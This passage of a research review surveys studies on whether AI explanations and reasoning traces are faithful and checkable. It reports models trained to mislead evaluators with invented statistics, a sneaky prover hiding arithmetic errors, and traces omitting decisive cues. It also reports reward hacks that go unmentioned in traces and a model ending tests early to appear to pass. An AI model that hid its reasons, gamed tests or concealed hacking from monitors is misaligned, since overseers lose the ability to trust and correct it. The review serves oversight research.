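Comparing a response with others, which the paper calls reflect-and-rephrase, worked in mathematics. The editor reads several other responses to the same problem, notes where they disagree with the original, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. Suppose an explanation concludes that a train arrives at 14:10, but most other responses convert hours to minutes differently and get 14:40. The rewritten explanation would keep the original answer but warn the reader about the conversion. For Tulu on GSM8K, raters had accepted some wrong answers when shown no explanation, and this method raised the share of those that they caught from 42% to 61%.

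The method did not reliably help with factual questions. Zhu and colleagues think this is because an inconsistency in a calculation can reveal an error, whereas a factual claim has to be checked separately. Several responses may also repeat the same popular misconception. The method lowered Tulu's score by 0.069 on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite such misconceptions.

For factual questions, the researchers tried "oracle-rephrase". The editor lists the claims in an explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each one, and the editor adds a visible note to any claim judged false or impossible to verify. This raised the balanced score for all three models on both factual benchmarks. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much stronger than the models whose explanations it checked, so raters may have improved mainly because they received its second opinion. An overseer with access to such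 a model could ask it the original question. Nobody tested either method on people.

Both methods added information that the original explanation did not contain. The criterion of new information requires only information beyond the question and the answer, and the model that made the mistake can supply plenty of that. REV has the same limitation. In the cleaning-contract example, explanation D already adds information and points to a clause, but the manager would benefit from a note by someone who had read clause 12.3 and found that it forbids leaving early.

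### Training on human approval

Many developers train models on human feedback. People rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve convincing errors, this training could teach a model to produce more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility on two tasks.

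In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so evaluators could check only parts of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

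The researchers used three rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The table compares the models before and after training. Wrong acceptance is measured only on questions that both versions answered incorrectly.

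| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong acceptance before training | Wrong acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

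The trained reading model's arguments contained fewer contradictions and supported wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. In one case, it generated an argument that redirecting funds to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds, backed by what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" indicated that the answer was correct. The argument added information and specific figures, so it did well on two of the three criteria. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones. One program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

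When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for giving the true answer, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem and that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

However, the results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. If they are right about the bugs, the experiment still shows that people can fail to spot the errors of a model trained on a bad reward, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such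 a model.

### Prover-verifier games

Rewarding a model only for correct answers has a different drawback, which is that its working doesn't have to make sense. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to get grade-school mathematics problems right. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

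The researchers' remedy was a game between models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The prover has two roles, which it receives through its instructions. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. Training proceeds in rounds:

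1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions join the examples for the next verifier, which learns to resist the latest tricks.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depended on how far a solution's score exceeded the average for that problem. The table shows the rewards for a solution scoring 0.8 above average and for any solution scoring at or below average.

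| Role | Right, 0.8 above average | Wrong, 0.8 above average | Not above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore loses points both for correct solutions that the verifier finds unconvincing and for convincing errors, which a reward based on approval alone would encourage. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding approval alone, and let the prover train in each round until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

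In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game's equilibria have both properties if the prover can produce any solution. Real models only approximate this, and the researchers could test the verifier against only a few kinds of attack.

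The results depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier's own training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a much smaller verifier, the solutions became gibberish, perhaps because the verifier could not check them at all. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions became hard to read, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

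### What people could check

To test whether the game helps human overseers as well as the small verifier, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so one who accepted everything would have scored 50%. The wrong solutions included the helpful prover's honest mistakes, which are the kind an overseer would normally face.

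Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had with its solutions from before training, although the prover was now much better at mathematics. This is good evidence that training against a small model can also help people. But the contractors never judged answers without the working, so the experiment doesn't show how much seeing the working helped them.

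The same training also produced a model, the "sneaky prover", that was good at hiding errors. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounded up to four gallons instead of three. Its final answer was that each flatmate should pay $100, when the correct amount is $75. The rest of the solution was clear and correct. In a pilot study, contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, though the researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws.

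Kirchner and colleagues took all their problems from one set of fairly easy mathematics questions with known answers, and excluded those the model always got right or always got wrong. For a contract or a medical question, developers may have no reliable answers to train on. The researchers hope that clear writing learned in mathematics will carry over to such subjects, but they did not test this.

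### Reducing the cost in accuracy

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. At those rates, a developer who chose the helpful prover because its solutions are easier to check would get 40 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 20. Suppose, for illustration, that overseers miss half of the errors in the less readable solutions, or 10 of the 20. They would have to miss fewer than 10 of the 40 errors in the more readable solutions to let fewer through.

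Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was higher than necessary because the same text had to both solve the problem and explain the solution. They proposed using a separate model to turn the working into a readable proof, and Kim and Lee built one. Kim and Lee first trained a solver to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. When the answer was right, more convincing translations received a higher reward. When it was wrong, the sign of the reward flipped, so among translations with above-average scores, the more convincing ones received a larger penalty.

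On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game was right only 22.3% of the time. Separating solving from translating almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. The models were also small and old.

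Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. The translations became shorter and more structured with training, but the rewriting experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that tidier text does not necessarily make errors easier to find. The translator also only has to preserve the solver's final answer, so it can replace the solver's argument with a different one that leads to the same result. A reader who checks the translation may therefore learn that the answer is right without learning how the solver reached it.

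## Tests of whether the stated reason is the model's real reason

A translated proof can be correct without showing how the solver reached its answer. Similarly, explanation E in the cleaning-contract example describes clause 12.3 accurately and meets all three criteria, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the lawyer's remark.

The manager can't discover this by reading E, because a model that had relied on the clause could have written the same sentence. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as faithful ones. To find out whether a stated reason is the real one, someone has to change the question and see whether the answer changes.

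### Planting a hint

One way to do this is to plant an influence on purpose:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added hint that favours a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its explanation or reasoning trace admits that the hint played a part.

In the contract example, the manager would ask the question with and without the lawyer's remark. If the answer changes and the explanation mentions only clause 12.3, it has left out something decisive. The clause may still have contributed, since the model might have needed both the clause and the remark to answer yes. A model's answers also vary by chance, so a careful tester would ask each version several times.

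According to Hase and Potts' *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 by showing that models interpret the evidence in a question selectively to reach a conclusion that seems fixed in advance. In 2025, Anthropic planted hints in questions for its reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model switched its answer to match the hint, its trace included this reason only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

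Hase and Potts tested newer open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They gave the models two-option questions and added cues such as the user's own opinion, a fake answer key, or a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. One set of cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU questions 35% of the time, and another set 16%. A second model, the monitor, then read each trace and predicted what gpt-oss-120b would have answered without the cue. On sentence pairs from SNLI, the monitor recognised only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. The cues and scoring differ too much from Anthropic's for a direct comparison, but in both sets of results the traces usually omitted a cue that had changed the answer.

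Before any special training, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did no better at disclosing the cues in this test than one with 4 billion. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason at greater length didn't help much either.

In one of the paper's examples, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning, and the user adds, "I think the answer is no". This remark made gpt-oss-120b answer no. Hase and Potts write that the model's trace didn't mention the user's opinion, but the trace they print does. It includes the user's view that the answer is no, followed by an argument that taking the doughnut was rude but minor. It omits that the opinion decided the answer. A test that only searched for a mention of the opinion would have passed this trace.

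Planted hints can reveal only the influences that a tester thinks to plant. They also reveal nothing when the model ignores them, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that the strongest models increasingly do. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the company lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that resists a crude hint may still respond to subtler ones, so a test that no longer finds failures doesn't show that the explanations have become faithful.

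### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Another test, called counterfactual simulatability, doesn't need a hint. Someone reads a model's answer and explanation, predicts how the model will answer a related question, and compares the prediction with the model's actual answer. For example, if the manager left out the lawyer's remark, a reader of explanation E would predict that the model would still answer yes, because clause 12.3 hasn't changed, but the model would answer no.

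Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) developed this test for large language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, using a language model to write the related questions. They measured how accurate the predictions were with an explanation but not without one. Some of the questions were also poor tests of an explanation, because predicting the model's answer required information that even a perfectly faithful explanation would not include. For example, a model explained that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the related question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

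When questions have known answers, an explanation can also help a reader predict a model's answers without describing how the model works. A good calculus lesson, for example, does this if the model usually gets calculus questions right. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) therefore used questions with no objectively right answer, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's answer to a new one. None of the explanation methods tested, including the model's own written explanations, consistently made GPT-4's predictions better than they were with no explanations. The two models studied were small and are now obsolete.

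*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports better results for 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people described by a short list of features, for example whether a patient has heart disease. The related question described a similar person whose details differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The paper measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

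`normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)`

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the normalised gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave normalised gains of 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% was impossible because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the actual gain was 36%, and the researchers estimated that the highest possible gain was about 78%.

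The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle. A reader who saw only the first choice would have had no cause to doubt the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The researchers count an explanation as highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and in between 5.8% and 15.1% for the other models they list.

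The researchers also tested whether models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from another family. The table shows the normalised gain from each kind of explanation, averaged over three models per family.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage (percentage points) |
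|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models explained themselves slightly better than outsiders did, and the advantage is statistically significant. But the outsiders' explanations gave roughly 90% of the benefit without any access to how the model had reached its answer. Different models may weigh the same factors, so an outsider's explanation could be broadly accurate too. Even so, of the total gain, only the small advantage in the last column is evidence that a model can report on its own reasoning.

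### When people make the predictions

All the predictors in that study were models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways and collected predictions for 100 questions of each kind.

| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
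|---|---|---|
| Added supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a word such as "some" or "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the explanations produced only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that increase in confidence may have come from considering the question a second time, since nobody reconsidered it without seeing an explanation.

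People predicted the model's answers best when its explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, an explanation that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students helped one participant predict the model's answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a plausible detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

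Models gained far more from the same kinds of explanation than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from the models guessing more often, because they could decline to make a prediction. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* may therefore not carry over to human overseers.

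### Training models to admit influences

Hase and Potts used the prediction test to train models. In each round, the model answers questions that contain cues, and the monitor tries to predict from the trace what the model would have answered without the cues. When a trace misleads the monitor, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and the researchers keep the rewrite only if the monitor then predicts correctly. They then train the model to produce the successful traces and avoid the misleading ones.

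Accuracy alone would flatter a monitor that always reports no influence, because the cues leave most answers unchanged. The researchers therefore combined the share of real influences that the monitor caught (recall) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared (specificity):

`balanced score = √(recall × specificity)`

A monitor that never reports an influence scores zero. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions. On SNLI, the monitor's recall rose from 12% to 87%, and it wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The models' accuracy on the questions typically changed by only one or two points.

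After training, gpt-oss-120b argued in its trace for the doughnut case that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answered no. The training rewards a model for disclosing what influenced it, but the model can remain as easily influenced as before. The disclosure is still a large improvement for an overseer, because a manager who reads that the lawyer's opinion decided the answer knows to look for a better reason.

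The improvement carried over to kinds of cue the models had not seen in training, but less well to cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the balanced score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. A model with this training might admit that a lawyer's confidence had influenced its answer but fail to mention the influence of a lawyer's doubts.

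When Hase and Potts trained models on ordinary related questions instead of cues, predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On two of the four question sets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, and the traces contributed nothing. Training on cues also didn't improve results on ordinary questions. So the method can teach a model to disclose a recognisable kind of influence, but there is little evidence yet that it makes explanations faithful in general.

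### Scoring what a model writes

Rewarding a model for how its text reads can make its explanations less faithful. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google looked for reward hacking in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

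Over the course of training, the model used words associated with reward hacking 61% less often. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

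If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, these figures imply that silent hacks increased about fourfold. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. By the end, the 100 had become 126, of which about 46 were silent and 80 were not. Someone who judged progress by the words in the traces would have seen a 61% fall while the model was hacking more.

Naru News describes an earlier OpenAI experiment with a similar outcome. When training penalised a model's written reasoning, the model cheated less but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

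The same thing could happen with the three criteria. Suppose a developer rewards explanations that cite specific clauses and penalises answers that admit to following a user's opinion. The model could score well on both counts by learning to write explanation E. It would cite clause 12.3 whenever the clause existed, while the lawyer's remark still decided the answer. Using the criteria as a reward might create this pressure, but using them only to judge explanations after training doesn't.

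Hase and Potts avoid part of the problem because their reward depends on whether a trace correctly predicts the model's behaviour. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward traces for containing information about the model's output. This method doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. They applied it to three models whose traces had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three improved.

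### Two readings of the evidence

Barez and colleagues (2025) take the sceptical view in their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. There is a strong case for it. Traces often leave out the influence that decided the answer, and an explanation written by a model from another family can predict a model's behaviour nearly as well as the model's own explanation. People become more confident after reading explanations without becoming much better at predicting the model. Hase and Potts think people keep relying on traces anyway because the traces are accessible and plausible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concedes that its measure describes the average case, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The models it tested also had no obvious reason to conceal anything, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a model that did.

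Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning traces are worth monitoring for signs that a model intends to misbehave, even though some misbehaviour will escape notice. Naru News reports an OpenAI experiment in which a model ended tests early to make its work appear to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

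Both readings can be right because a trace can be good enough to catch misconduct without being good enough to certify a reason. A trace that reports cheating is useful even if most traces would have left it out. But to certify that clause 12.3 was the real reason, an overseer has to assume that the trace would have mentioned any other influence. Suppose that remarks like the lawyer's change 35% of a model's answers, and that its traces report this influence in a quarter of those cases and in no others. If a trace doesn't report the influence, the probability that the remark decided the answer falls only from 35% to 29%. If traces reported the influence in 87% of those cases, as on SNLI after training, the probability would fall to about 7%.

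### Reasoning that models don't write down

A trace can show only the reasoning that a model writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make traces less informative: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains, for example by leaving something out when instructed to.

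OpenAI found that models reason better without a trace when the base model, the version before later training, is better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. The researchers call reasoning without a trace and controlling the trace imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also reason better without a trace.

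In March 2026, OpenAI published a more reassuring result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But there were already exceptions. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some had weakened faster than the institute expected.

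The contract question is easy enough that a current model might answer it without writing any reasoning. If so, a trace that discussed only clause 12.3 would be no better evidence of the model's real reason than explanation E. Most users of commercial systems don't have access to full traces, and having it would not solve the manager's problem.

### One answer or many

An overseer who can question the model repeatedly can test whether something in the prompt affects its answers. For example, a manager asking about a contract can remove a lawyer's hopeful remark and ask again. Repeating this with many contracts gives an estimate of how often such remarks matter. If the manager tests 60 contracts and no answer changes, the true rate is probably below about 5%, because a higher rate would produce at least one change in at least 95% of such 60-contract tests. If nine answers change and no explanation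 mentions the remark, the manager has evidence that the explanations omit something that affected the answers, which none of the 60 explanations could have revealed alone.

This estimate would apply only to that remark, that version of the model and similar contracts. The manager might never think to test whether the model also favours customers over suppliers. But past answers can suggest what to test. If the model cites termination clauses in every explanation yet answers yes more often when a request sounds hopeful, the tone of the request is an obvious thing to test.

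The manager may not need any of these tests to decide about one contract. Zhu and colleagues separate predicting what a model will do from judging whether its answer is correct. To judge correctness, an overseer who can inspect the reasons can treat the model like an advocate, whose motives don't matter if the evidence is good.

But an advocate may leave out unhelpful evidence, so the model's real reason still somewhat affects how far to trust a successful check. Suppose, as before, that 10% of the model's answers are wrong and that reading clause 12.3 exposes four in five of those errors. If the clause reads as the model described, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 2%. If hopeful remarks push the model towards yes and raise its error rate to 30%, the chance of error after the same check is about 8%. The manager would then have more reason to search the contract for a clause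 that overrides 12.3.

Faithfulness matters much more when the overseer can't check the reasons or when the real reason could be unacceptable. An employer might confirm that a rejected applicant lacks the experience that a model cites, but the rejection would still be unfair if the model doesn't reject applicants of another sex for the same gap. To find out, the employer would have to compare the model's decisions on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, as the researchers did when they swapped the pedestrians in GPT-5.2's dilemma.
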